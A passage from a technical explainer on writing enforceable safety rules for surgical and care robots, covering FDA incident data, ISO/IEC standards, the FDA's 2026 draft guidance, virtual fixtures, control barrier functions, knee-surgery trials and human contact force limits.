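|---|---|---|
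| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Device malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other | 1,028 | 9.7% |

Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports. Electricity arced from instruments in 10.5%, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%. System errors accounted for 5% and problems with the video image for 2.6%.

A rule in the controller could prevent only some of these events. It can limit unintended movement if the sensors detect it. It can do little about a piece of metal snapping off, which calls for stronger instruments, inspection and a limit on how many times a hospital may reuse them. A rule may help prevent arcing when the cause is current applied at the wrong moment rather than damaged insulation.

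Reported deaths and injuries together averaged 83.4 per 100,000 procedures and stayed roughly constant over the years. This rate can't be treated as the risk of robotic surgery because of how the database's reports are collected and what they can establish. American law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, while hospitals have narrower duties and surgeons and patients report voluntarily. A report of a death also doesn't establish that the robot caused it, since patients also die of their illness or of complications unrelated to the robot.

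Some events never reach the FDA's database. In *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications*, Cooper, Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with court records and news coverage. They found eight cases that were reported late, incorrectly or not at all, including five for which the FDA had no report. Eight cases cannot establish how common the problem is, but they show that the database misses even some accidents serious enough to reach court or the news.

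The reports are therefore more useful to a company writing rules as a list of things that can happen than as a source of probabilities. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, lists dangers that autonomy can add, including a machine that carries out an error before the user can interrupt it, a system that fails to adapt to unusual anatomy, and a clinician who defers to the machine when it is wrong or loses track of what it is doing. The reports, which date from 2000 to 2013, provide almost no evidence of how often these would happen because they describe robots under a surgeon's direct control.

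### The parts of a usable rule

"The robot must not apply current while the hook is outside the camera's view" is much closer to a program than "do not harm", but a programmer would still need to know whether it applies to every instrument, how the controller locates the hook, and what the controller should do if it can't. A usable rule needs five parts, shown here for the cautery hook with invented but plausible numbers.

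| Part | What it settles | Cautery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the rule applies | While the robot frees the gallbladder with the hook |
| Measured quantity | What the controller checks | Distance *d* from the hook's tip to the edge of the camera's view |
| Threshold | The value that triggers a response | *d* below 8 mm |
| Response | What the robot does | Switch off the current and stop advancing the hook |
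| Fallback | What happens if the measurement or the response fails | Keep the current off if *d* is unknown; if the generator does not switch off, disconnect it through a separate relay and sound an alarm |

The controller can calculate *d* from the joint sensors of the arms that hold the hook and the camera. Treat the camera's view as a cone that widens with distance. Let *Z* be the depth of the tip in front of the camera, *r* its distance from the centre line of the view and *α* the angle between the centre line and the edge. Then

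*d* = *Z* tan *α* − *r*.

If the tip is 80 mm in front of the camera and *α* is 30°, the view at that depth has a radius of about 46 mm. A tip 30 mm from the centre line is therefore 16 mm inside the edge.

The threshold cannot be zero, because the hook would already be leaving the picture when the controller reacted. Let *v* be the greatest speed at which the tip and the edge of the view can approach each other, *τ* the delay before the current is off, and *e* the largest likely error in *d*. The threshold should be at least

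*v τ* + *e*.

At 50 mm per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and an error of 3 mm, this comes to 5 + 3 = 8 mm. The speed *v* includes movement of both the camera and the hook, since either can move the hook out of the camera's view.

The formula calculates only whether the tip is inside the cone, so a designer would have to account for tips that are inside it but hidden by smoke or the edge of the liver. A second check, made by software that recognises the instrument in the picture, would cover some of those cases. The rule would then allow current only if both checks succeeded.

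A cautery tip stays hot for a few seconds after the current stops. Pulling the hook back automatically might drag it across tissue that nobody can see, so the rule makes the robot stop advancing instead. The fallback also covers a controller that has lost track of its true position, as happened in the mouse experiment. If the controller detects this, it should treat the hook as out of view.

Products already on the market address parts of the same problem. Agler describes software from Covidien that recognises surgical instruments in the video and marks on the screen where one left the view, leaving the response to the surgeon. Moon Surgical's Maestro system automatically moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture, which makes the hazardous situation less likely. As described, neither function switches off an electric current.

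### When stopping is not safe

Switching off the current is a good response because a cold hook does nothing. Stopping is the safe state for many machines for the same reason. An industrial robot, for example, stops when someone opens its cage door, which removes most of the danger.

Suppose a surgical robot is holding a bleeding vessel closed with forceps when it detects a sensor fault. If it cuts power to its motors, its grip may loosen and let the vessel bleed. If it freezes in place, the vessel stays closed for the moment, but the patient's breathing moves the tissue, which can tear against the rigid forceps. The arm may also block the surgeon from reaching the vessel.

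A safer response would be to:

- keep the grip force steady and let the arm give slightly as the tissue moves
- stop every other movement
- tell the surgeon what the forceps are holding and why the robot has stopped
- release the vessel only when the surgeon confirms that a clip or another clamp has closed it.

Engineers call a machine "fail-operational" if it can keep performing an essential function after a fault. Meeting this requirement makes the robot more expensive, because it needs reserve power for the grip and a second way to measure force in case the first has failed. The rule also has to cover the time after the stop, because a surgeon who has been watching the robot work for half an hour may need several seconds to understand the situation. The robot must hold the vessel for at least that long.

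Stopping a robot during surgery carries risks even when the patient is not bleeding. In 10.4% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed, the team interrupted the operation to restart the system, switch to a technique without the robot or reschedule. Switching technique was the most common, at 7.3% of all reports, and can mean a larger wound or more time under anaesthetic. A company that writes "stop if in doubt" into every rule may therefore replace a small risk with a different, larger one.

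Care robots pose the same problem. A robot that stops halfway through lifting someone from a bed leaves them hanging in the air, so its safe state is to lower them slowly onto a supporting surface. A powered frame that helps a person walk should not go limp between steps. The designer therefore has to specify a safe state for each stage of the task.

### The judgement inside a threshold

Most of the 8 mm in the cautery rule comes from physics, but part of it depends on what counts as likely in "the largest likely error." An error that occurs once in a thousand measurements might be 3 mm, and one that occurs once in a million might be 6 mm, so someone has to decide how rare an error the rule should cover.

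A wider margin would also make the operation longer. At a depth of 80 mm, the 8 mm margin prevents the robot from using the hook in the outer 32% of the picture. A 16 mm margin would rule out 57%, so the robot would have to keep moving the camera. Suppose trials showed that the wider margin would prevent one more bowel burn per million operations but add two minutes to each. Preventing that burn would require over 33,000 hours of additional anaesthesia, which has its own risks. Trials can supply these numbers, but they cannot determine how many hours of anaesthesia it is reasonable to accept to prevent one burn.

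Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable. The standard does not specify an acceptable level, but it requires the company's top management to set a policy for making this decision that takes account of regulations, standards and the state of the art. Regulators review the result. Agler writes in her slides that companies should reduce the new risks of autonomous functions "to an acceptable level", without giving a number, and lists ways to produce evidence, from bench tests and animal studies to clinical studies and tests with users. European law is worded more strictly and requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

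Surgeons also make some of the choices, such as how wide to draw a forbidden region on each patient's scan. Patients normally have a say only by consenting to the operation as a whole, and few will ever learn that the surgeon had a margin to choose.

With a task-level rule, the moral question in "do not harm" remains, but different people answer it earlier and record their answer as a number. An outsider can see 8 mm, ask for the reasons and object. But a number in a specification is easy to mistake for a fact, and an engineer who inherits it ten years later may not know that someone weighed burns against anaesthesia to choose it. ISO 14971 partly guards against this by requiring manufacturers to keep a record that links each hazard to its risk estimate and its controls.

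### What the standards require

The main standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2019 and amended in 2023. It adds requirements for "robotically assisted surgical equipment" to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It relies mainly on two concepts from the general standard.

"Basic safety" is freedom from unacceptable risk that physical hazards, such as electric shock or crushing, cause directly when the equipment works normally or has a single fault. "Essential performance" is the performance of a clinical function whose loss, or decline beyond limits that the manufacturer specifies, would create an unacceptable risk. A surgical robot's ability to hold an instrument still is one example. The manufacturer must set a limit on unintended movement, and that limit will be far smaller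 for an eye surgery robot than for an abdominal surgery robot. Two robots can therefore comply with the standard while following quite different task-level rules.

ISO 13482, from 2014, covers three types of personal care robots outside medicine: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants that support a person's movements, and robots that carry people. Manufacturers must first assess the risks, then reduce them in the same order of preference as in ISO 14971, with safe design first and information for users last. The standard lists typical hazards, including contact with moving parts (the next section covers limits on contact force) and incorrect decisions by the robot. It requires a design that keeps the risk from incorrect decisions acceptable, and the manufacturer must again work out what that means for the task. ISO has circulated a draft revision that widens the title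 to service robots in general.

A care robot can satisfy ISO 13482 and still leave someone worse off. BS 8611, the British guide that incorporated the EPSRC's principles, extends risk assessment to "ethical hazards", meaning possible sources of damage to psychological, social or environmental well-being. Its 2016 edition lists 20 of them, including deception, loss of privacy and excessive attachment to a robot. The British Standards Institution issued a new edition in 2023.

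Some ethical hazards lead to rules that a robot can follow. "Do not record video in the bathroom" has a scope, a measured quantity (the robot's position on its map of the house) and an obvious response. Deception is much harder to turn into a rule, because a robot cannot measure whether a lonely person has come to believe that it is fond of them. The designer can avoid giving the robot phrases that encourage this belief, and a relative or care worker can watch for signs of it. Treating an ethical problem as a hazard therefore makes someone responsible for it and puts it on file, but doesn't guarantee a task-level rule.

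### The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026

In September 2026, the US FDA's device centre issued a draft that appears to be its first formal guidance on surgical robots, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by Medmarc, which insures device companies. The draft describes what a manufacturer should include when it asks for permission to sell a robotically assisted surgical device. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to justify another approach.

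The FDA's 50-page draft guidance for surgical robots sets out criteria for system stability and latency, control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology and cybersecurity (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It also covers sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

Latency is the delay between the surgeon's hand movement and its visible result. If the picture is 0.2 seconds late and the instrument moves at 50 mm per second, the tip is 10 mm ahead of where the surgeon sees it. Stability means that the control system settles after a disturbance instead of swinging back and forth. Latency can reduce stability, because a controller that corrects errors using old measurements can push too far each time and make the swings larger. Motion control concerns how closely the instrument follows its command. All three directly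 affect thresholds like the one for the cautery hook, where the delay contributed 5 of the 8 mm.

The draft applies to teleoperated systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous surgical robots and those whose console is outside the patient's operating room, although the FDA considers that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them, Medmarc writes. Robots that most need written rules, because no hand guides each movement, therefore fall outside the FDA's most detailed advice on the subject. (An FDA discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises, belongs with the later section on learned behaviour.)

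The exclusion matters for companies that want to add autonomy to an existing product. Agler warns that this change may move a device from the moderate-risk class into one that requires the FDA's most demanding form of approval, and she advises companies to contact the agency early. Medmarc also reports that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

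Industry and patient groups commented on the draft. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, they wanted the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance and answer questions about animal tests and simulation. Targeted News Service reported that the Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device manufacturers, urged the agency in a letter of 23 November to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive.

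Prescriptive and risk-based requirements differ in how they divide the judgement about acceptable risk between the regulator and the company. Under a prescriptive requirement, the regulator specifies the test or limit and every company meets it. This makes robots easy to compare, but a limit that suits one operation may be pointless or dangerous in another. Under a risk-based requirement, each company chooses a limit and defends it with evidence. The limit can then fit the task, but the company that sets it also profits from selling the robot, and the regulator needs enough expertise to notice a weak argument.

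The FDA will probably keep working on the draft for some time. Surgical robots are again among its guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For the machines that the draft leaves out, the FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to a workshop on 2 and 3 December to discuss their experience of autonomous and remotely operated devices. Medmarc reports that the agenda included terminology, technical questions, probable benefits and risks, and future policy.

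## Limits on position, speed and force

To enforce the cautery rule, the controller only has to switch off a current. Keeping a blade away from a vessel is harder, because the surgeon or the planner is still moving the blade and the controller has to change that movement without halting the operation. The controller can limit where the tool goes, how fast it approaches or how hard it presses.

### Virtual fixtures

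Louis Rosenberg coined the term "virtual fixture" in the early 1990s while studying remotely operated robots at a US Air Force laboratory. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Virtual Fixture Generation Based on Intra-Operative 3D Image Feedback*, compare a virtual fixture to a ruler that keeps a line straight while the hand moves the pencil. Unlike a real ruler, a virtual one can sit inside a patient's body and disappear when the surgeon no longer needs it.

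A guiding fixture draws the tool towards a point or along a path, while a forbidden-region fixture keeps it out of a volume. *MINARO DRS* (Vossel, Theisgen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that uses both for laminectomy, an operation that removes part of the bony arch over the spinal canal. The surgeon first steers a light robotic arm to the right place on the spine, then holds a small milling tool at the end of the arm.

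Ten neurosurgeons tried the first step on a model spine. With a guiding fixture and the monitor switched off, they stopped an average of 0.21 mm from the target after 11.7 seconds. With only a display of the tool's position, they stopped 1.97 mm away after 19.9 seconds, but the display counted anything within 3 mm as a success, so they had little reason to come closer. Eight still wanted the fixture and the display together, and five of them said they found it hard to trust the machine's guidance fully or wanted to check it on the screen.

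### Springs and hard stops

The simplest forbidden region behaves like a spring. Let *p* be the depth in millimetres to which the tool has passed the boundary. The robot pushes back with a force

*F* = *k p*,

where *k* is the stiffness in newtons per millimetre. Outside the forbidden region the force is zero. If *k* is 1 and the surgeon pushes with 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram apple, the tool comes to rest 2 mm past the boundary. If the boundary lies 2 mm from a vessel, the tool is then touching the vessel.

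A stiffer spring reduces the depth, but only up to a point, partly because the hand control can only push back so hard. The one Varga and Poncelet (2025) used in *A Shared Control Approach to Robot-Assisted Cataract Surgery Training for Novice Surgeons* exerts at most 3.3 newtons, which most people can overcome with a few fingers.

The other limit on *k* is vibration. The controller calculates the force at intervals, so it pushes slightly too hard as the tool leaves the boundary, and the tool begins to vibrate. A common rule of thumb is that *k* must stay below 2*b*/*T*, where *b* is the damping from friction in the device and *T* is the time between updates. If *b* is 0.002 newton-seconds per millimetre, *k* must stay below 4 newtons per millimetre at 1,000 updates per second, and below 0.4 at 100 updates per second. Force-feedback devices therefore often update 500 to 1,000 times a second,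 the range that Abayazid (2026) gives in *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*.

Designers usually add damping in software too, a force that opposes the tool's speed rather than its depth. In *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons*, Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues (2021) combine a spring with a damper that fades in as the tool goes deeper, so the surgeon doesn't feel a jolt at the boundary. Their design also has a setting for the tool's maximum allowed depth.

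With a hard stop, the controller removes the part of the commanded movement that would cross the boundary, however hard the surgeon pushes. On a teleoperated robot, the surgeon's hand may keep moving while the instrument stays still. A person cannot move the MINARO robot's joints by pushing on them, so its controller measures the surgeon's push and calculates how fast the robot should move in response. At a boundary, the controller can set the speed across the boundary to zero. Navio, a handheld tool for knee surgery, instead withdraws or slows its burr.

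A springlike boundary lets the surgeon push past it, which helps when the boundary might be in the wrong place. A misplaced hard stop could prevent the surgeon from reaching a bleeding vessel, so a hard stop needs an override. Hard stops make more sense where the anatomical map is reliable and the surgeon has no good reason to cross the boundary.

### Control barrier functions

An ordinary hard stop lets the tool arrive at full speed, and a heavy arm cannot stop instantly. A control barrier function slows the tool on the way. It is a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe. For the rule "keep the blade at least 2 mm from this vessel", with *d* as the distance in millimetres,

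*h* = *d* − 2.

The controller then permits only movements that satisfy

*dh/dt* ≥ −*αh*.

The left side is the rate at which the spare distance changes, and it is negative when the tool approaches the vessel. The designer chooses *α*. If it is 5 per second, a tool 4 mm from the vessel has *h* = 2 and may approach at no more than 10 mm per second. At 2.5 mm, *h* is 0.5 and the limit is 2.5 mm per second. At 2 mm the tool may not approach at all, though it may slide along the vessel or move away.

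A tool that starts 4 mm away and always approaches as fast as the rule permits is at a distance of

*d* = 2 + 2*e*^(−5*t*)

after *t* seconds. That is 2.16 mm after half a second and 2.01 mm after a full second, and it never falls to 2.

The controller can apply this limit as a filter that replaces the velocity the surgeon or planner requests with the closest permitted one. Suppose the tool is 2.5 mm from the vessel and the surgeon requests 6 mm per second towards it and 8 mm per second along it. The filter reduces the first to 2.5 mm per second and leaves the second unchanged, so the surgeon can keep dissecting beside the vessel. Engineers can apply the same filter to the output of a learned policy.

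Because *dh/dt* measures how fast the gap closes, the rule also covers a vessel that moves. If breathing carries the vessel towards the same tool at 3 mm per second, the tool must back away at 0.5 mm per second to keep the closing speed at 2.5 mm per second. To do this, the controller has to know the vessel's speed, and the tool needs room to retreat, which it doesn't have if it must stay 2 mm from each of two vessels that are 3 mm apart.

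The choice of *α* is a compromise. A value of 1 would hold the tool to 2 mm per second at a distance of 4 mm, which would make the operation tediously slow. A value of 20 would allow 40 mm per second but require much harder braking. A tool that follows the limit exactly must slow down at a rate of *α*²*h*, which at 4 mm is 50 mm per second squared when *α* is 5 and 800 when *α* is 20. If the motors can't brake that hard, the mathematical guarantee does not apply to the real robot. (A later section covers how engineers prove that a boundary controller works.)

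### Registration error and delay

This section has so far assumed that the vessel's exact position is known. In practice the controller often relies on a scan, and aligning the scan with the patient leaves a registration error. Small errors of angle matter because the displacement they cause grows with distance from the point of rotation. If the software rotates the scan 1° too far around a point 60 mm from the vessel, it misplaces the vessel by about 1 mm.

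With a registration error of up to 1 mm, a vessel that appears to be 3 mm away may be only 2 mm away. The measured distance must therefore stay above 3 mm. Delay requires a further allowance. If the measurement is 50 milliseconds old and the controller caps the approach speed at 10 mm per second, the tool may have come 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 mm closer since then. The full margin is

2 + *e* + *vτ* = 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 mm,

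where *e* is the registration error, *v* the greatest approach speed and *τ* the delay. The last two terms are the same ones that set the threshold for the cautery hook.

| Included in the margin | Margin | Rule at a measured 4 mm | Rule at a measured 2.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel rule only | 2 mm | Approach at up to 10 mm/s | Approach at up to 2.5 mm/s |
| Registration error of 1 mm | 3 mm | Approach at up to 5 mm/s | Retreat at 2.5 mm/s or more |
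| Registration error and 50 ms delay | 3.5 mm | Approach at up to 2.5 mm/s | Retreat at 5 mm/s or more |

The allowance for delay is conservative, since a tool near the boundary will already have slowed down. If the vessel also moves, *v* must include its speed.

A wider margin reduces the tissue on which the surgeon can use the robot. Around a vessel 4 mm across, a 2 mm margin closes off a ring with a cross-section of about 38 mm², and a 3.5 mm margin closes off about 82 mm². If a tumour lies within that ring, someone has to remove it without the robot or accept a smaller margin.

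Laminectomy requires more accuracy than a planned boundary can provide. The surgeon wants to cut through the bone, but the membrane beneath it is only about 0.3 mm thick. Vossel and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.59 mm between the planned and actual positions of the tool tip. A boundary drawn exactly at the far side of the bone could therefore let the burr through the membrane, while one set back far enough to be safe would always leave some bone.

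They solved this by starting with the boundary 1 mm short. The surgeon removes all the bone up to it, looks at what is left and moves the boundary forward by 0.1 mm, then repeats this until satisfied. In a test on blocks of hard plastic backed by soft foam, seven of the ten neurosurgeons went no more than 0.3 mm too deep. Two went between 0.4 and 0.5 mm into the foam, possibly on purpose. The last switched on the burr before activating the robot's control, so the controller was not yet enforcing a boundary when the burr pulled itself into the block.

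The surgeons also cut through model vertebrae, with a sausage in place of the spinal cord. The robot cuts took 141 seconds on average and the manual cuts 65, although several surgeons said they would work more slowly by hand on a real patient. These tests were on plastic, and they depended on the surgeon being able to see the last layer of bone. They still show how a boundary can be useful when its position is uncertain by more than the task allows, as long as someone can check that position during the task.

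### What boundaries have achieved in knee surgery

The best clinical evidence comes from knee surgery. Acrobot (Active Constraint Robot) works much like Mako and "restricts motion to within a predefined volume" (The Engineer, *Robot knee surgery more accurate*). *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement* (Cobb, Henckel and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomised trial of Acrobot in operations that replace only the worn side of the joint. The trial included 28 knees in 27 patients. Surgeons used the robot on 13 knees and operated on the other 15 without it.

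The main outcome was the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone, measured from the front on a CT scan. All 13 knees in the robot group were within 2° of the plan, compared with 6 of the 15 others. If the robot had no effect, all 13 of its knees would be among the 19 accurate ones less than once in a thousand trials.

The operations took longer with the robot. Pain and function scores tended to be better in the first three months, but the trial was too small to establish that patients benefited. *Seven year follow up of a PRCT of robot assisted uni-compartmental knee* (Henckel, Alsop and colleagues, 2012) reports on 11 patients from each group who still had their original implants. The robot group averaged 183 out of 200 on one scale, compared with 138 for the conventional group, and two other scales also favoured the robot. Surgeons had already replaced three of the conventional implants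 because of pain, and leaving those patients out probably made the conventional group look better than it was.

The study compared only 11 people with 11 others, and the research team included the robot's developers. Their conference abstract reports a paired statistical test, which is meant for matched patients, but doesn't describe any matching.

A much larger trial, RACER-Knee, tested the Mako arm in total knee replacements (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*). Ten British hospitals randomly assigned 168 patients to Mako and 171 to conventional surgery, with the same implants for both. To keep patients from guessing which surgery they had, surgeons made small sham cuts in the conventional group where the robot's tracking pins would have gone.

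Leg alignment differed from the plan by an average of 2.0° with the robot and 2.8° without it. But the main outcome was how far patients could forget about their artificial joint in daily life, scored from 0 to 100. After a year, the robot group averaged 49.2 and the conventional group 50.2. The adjusted difference was −1.5 points (95% confidence interval −7.5 to 4.5), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 12. Pain, walking and other outcomes were also similar.

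Robot-assisted knee replacements took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more than those done without the robot, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. Stryker, which makes the Mako robot, paid the extra cost of the robotic operations but took no part in the analysis. The researchers will follow the patients for ten years, which could still reveal a difference in how long the implants last.

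Earlier studies had looked more favourable. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes*, a pooled analysis from before RACER-Knee, found an advantage of 5.5 points on the same forgotten-joint score at six to twelve months, though results varied widely across its seven studies. RACER-Knee's interval just excludes an advantage that large. The results of a randomised trial of a different, handheld robot also conflict with RACER-Knee's. In *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues report an advantage for patients after a year, though they call the results preliminary.

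The evidence for partial knee replacement is more mixed. Kanakala, Sugand and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty*, combined 34 studies of 68,196 operations. With a robot, the odds of a further operation to exchange or remove the implant were 46% lower, and surgery took about 16 minutes longer. Only seven of the studies were randomised, and in the others the groups often differed in ways that could affect the results. In one study, the conventional patients were followed for 76 months and the robot patients for 49, so the conventional implants had much more time to fail.

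Four of the seven randomised reports appear to describe a single trial of 139 patients. *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (2017) reports that the trial's implants were placed more accurately with Mako. In figures collected by Kanakala and colleagues, none of the 55 robot-assisted knees had needed a further operation after five years, compared with two of the 49 conventional ones (4.1%). Scores for pain and function were almost identical. The two groups also received different types of implant, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the boundary.

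The boundary in these robots makes the surgeon's cuts match the plan more closely, as its designers intended, but whether the patient walks better depends on the plan itself. Edward Davis, one of RACER-Knee's two leaders, says that surgeons need to better understand the ideal position for a knee replacement before they can take advantage of the precision. The trial also provides little evidence on whether the boundary protects against rare injuries. Each group had 16 patients with serious adverse events, but an injury that happens once in 500 operations would probably not have occurred among 168 patients.

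### Boundaries in soft tissue

Six numbers describe where a rigid bone is, three for its position and three for orientation. If a surgeon fixes a marker to the bone, the software can move the whole boundary with the bone when the leg moves. MINARO's tracking camera can follow such markers 335 times a second, fast enough to compensate for the small movements that breathing causes in the spine.

A liver deforms, so its shape and location can't be fully described by the six numbers that give a rigid object's position and orientation. A boundary drawn from a scan taken the day before surgery may be accurate at one end of the organ and off by a centimetre at the other. The software has to measure the surface again during the operation and redraw the boundary to fit.

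Shi and colleagues did this with a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in its picture. They were working on the first cut through the chest wall in keyhole surgery. The software turns each picture into a cloud of points on the patient's surface and surrounds every point with a small repelling force. At a distance of *d* millimetres, one point pushes the tool away with a force of

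*F* = 2*K* / (1 + *e*^(*γd*)),

where *K* is the greatest force and *γ* sets how quickly it fades. If *K* is 5 newtons and *γ* is 0.5 per millimetre, the force is 5 newtons at the point itself, 2.7 at 2 mm and 0.8 at 5 mm. The forces from neighbouring points add up to a continuous wall, and when the patient moves, the next picture moves the wall. To save computing time, the software includes only points near the tool and looks further ahead when the tool moves faster. An attracting force guides the tool along the line of the planned cut.

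On a model chest, the method halved the error in placing the cut and shortened the task by 35%. But a camera outside the body can't show the vessels beneath the skin. The formula also has a weakness as a safety barrier. Each point pushes the tool directly away from itself, so if the tool got through the surface, the points would push it further in. The margin has to allow for tissue movement between pictures. At 30 pictures a second, tissue moving at 10 mm per second shifts by a third of a millimetre from one picture to the next.

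A correctly placed boundary can still be wrong for the stage of the operation. Hagmann and colleagues point out that in gallbladder removal the surgeon must not harm the duct and the artery while exposing them, but later has to cut them. Their software switches fixtures on and off as the task progresses. It determines the current stage from a digital twin, a simulation that copies the state of the real robot and its surroundings.

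They tested this on a training board, where people move rings between pins, because software can't yet reliably recognise the stage of a real operation. Novices seemed to benefit in some tasks. Switching between fixtures can jerk the tool if a force suddenly appears or disappears, so the software fades gradually from one fixture to the next.

Varga and Poncelet designed fixtures for training eye surgeons to remove cataracts (clouded lenses). A cone-shaped fixture guides the scalpel to the site of the first cut. It exerts no force in the middle of the cone, but outside that region it pulls the scalpel inwards, more strongly near the eye. A second fixture, shaped like half a sphere, is meant to keep instruments off the fragile inner surface of the cornea.

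Their test covered only the guiding cone. One person without medical training made 12 simulated cuts under each condition.

| Measure | No force | Simple spring | New fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per cut | 11.49 s | 10.27 s | 8.18 s |
| Time close to the target | 2.54 s | 1.12 s | 0.41 s |
| Average distance from the target while within 30 mm | 20.31 mm | 19.22 mm | 17.11 mm |

The spring pushed with up to 2.1 newtons and made the scalpel swing back and forth, while the new fixture needed only 0.8 newtons. A test with one participant can't show that the fixture trains surgeons, and the simulation left out the way a real eye deforms. It also isn't clear that less time near the eye is safer, because a scalpel that covers the last 30 mm in 0.41 seconds averages over 70 mm per second.

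A force limit avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a map. Tissue that has moved still pushes back when the tool touches it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Microsurgery Robots*, report that a surgeon threading an electrode into the inner ear must keep the force below 0.1 newtons, about the weight of 10 grams, and cannot see the electrode once it is inside. A robot with a suitable sensor can stop at that limit. Many surgical robots have no such sensor at the tip, and Abayazid cites studies in which people working by sight alone pressed up to 50% harder than necessary.

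Force limits work poorly for sharp or hot instruments, which still need a limit on position. A scalpel cuts an artery with very little force, and a cautery hook can burn tissue it barely touches.

### Robots near people

Robots can also hurt people with the outside of their arms. MINARO's designers chose an arm that weighs 8.2 kg, so it needs weaker motors than the heavy industrial arms that many surgical robots use. The arm moves only while someone is holding it. A robot that crosses a hospital ward or works in someone's kitchen has to move by itself, and its designers have mostly taken their limits from industry.

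ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for industrial robots that share a space with workers, describes two suitable methods. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops before they can touch. The smallest permitted distance is

*S* = *v_h*(*T_r* + *T_s*) + *v_r T_r* + *B* + *Z*.

Here *v_h* is the person's speed towards the robot, *v_r* is the robot's speed towards the person, *T_r* is the time the robot takes to react, and *T_s* is the time it then takes to stop. *B* is its braking distance, and *Z* is an allowance for sensor error. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving towards them at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. If *B* is 0.075 metres and *Z* is 0.15 metres, the distance is 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.15, or about 0.92 metres.

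A delivery robot in a wide corridor can keep almost a metre away from everyone, but a robot that hands someone a glass of water can't. It needs the second method, which permits contact but limits its force and pressure. The specification sets separate limits for different parts of the body. For every part except the head, it allows twice as much force in a brief collision, after which the person can recoil, as in sustained contact such as trapping.

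| Part of the body | Sustained contact | Brief collision |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |

A force limit can be turned into a speed limit. If a robot's moving parts have an effective mass of *m_r* and the part of the body that they hit has an effective mass of *m_h*, the highest permitted speed is

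*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m_r* + 1/*m_h*,

where *F* is the force limit and *k* the stiffness of that part of the body. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg gives a *μ* of 8 kg, so a limit of 280 newtons allows about 0.63 metres per second. Halving the force limit halves the speed.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated most of this material in its 2025 edition. It is still written for industry and doesn't cover medical or household robots. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, lets each manufacturer set the limits, and the industrial figures are an obvious starting point.

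The pressure limits are a poor fit for frail people because they come from experiments that recorded when pressure began to hurt healthy adults. A force that a factory worker would only notice may injure an 85-year-old with brittle bones or thin skin. Someone with nerve damage may feel no pain, and someone with dementia may not be able to report it. The higher limit for brief collisions assumes that the person can move away, which a patient lying against a bed rail may be unable to do.

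A push can also do harm without injuring the place it touches. Suppose that a person who weighs 50 kg stands with their centre of mass 8 cm in front of their heels and can't step back. A steady push at a height of 1.2 metres tips them over once it exceeds

50 × 9.8 × 0.08 / 1.2 ≈ 33 newtons.

That is less than a quarter of the sustained limit for the chest, and a fall can break a hip. For a robot beside someone unsteady on their feet, the useful limit is the push the person can withstand while standing, which a physiotherapist could estimate for each patient.

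Lowering every limit would not work either, because some care tasks require large forces. A robot that lifts the same person out of bed has to support about 490 newtons. Spread over 1,000 cm² of padding, that force produces a pressure of about 0.5 newtons per square centimetre, which is harmless for the length of a lift. The same force concentrated on a narrow bar under the knees could bruise or break the skin. A rule for lifting therefore has to limit the pressure at each point and how long it lasts, and the robot needs sensors in the padding to measure both.

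## Rules about order, permission and exceptions

A robot can stay within every limit on position, speed and force and still cut the wrong duct, or cut the right one too early. To avoid these mistakes, it needs rules about what must happen before an action, who or what must confirm it, and which circumstances change the requirement. Surgeons already follow such a rule when they remove a gallbladder.

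### The critical view of safety

The surgeon Steven Strasberg and his colleagues introduced the critical view of safety in 1995. A surgeon has achieved it when three conditions hold:

1. The hepatocystic triangle, the space between the liver, the cystic duct and the duct that drains the liver, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
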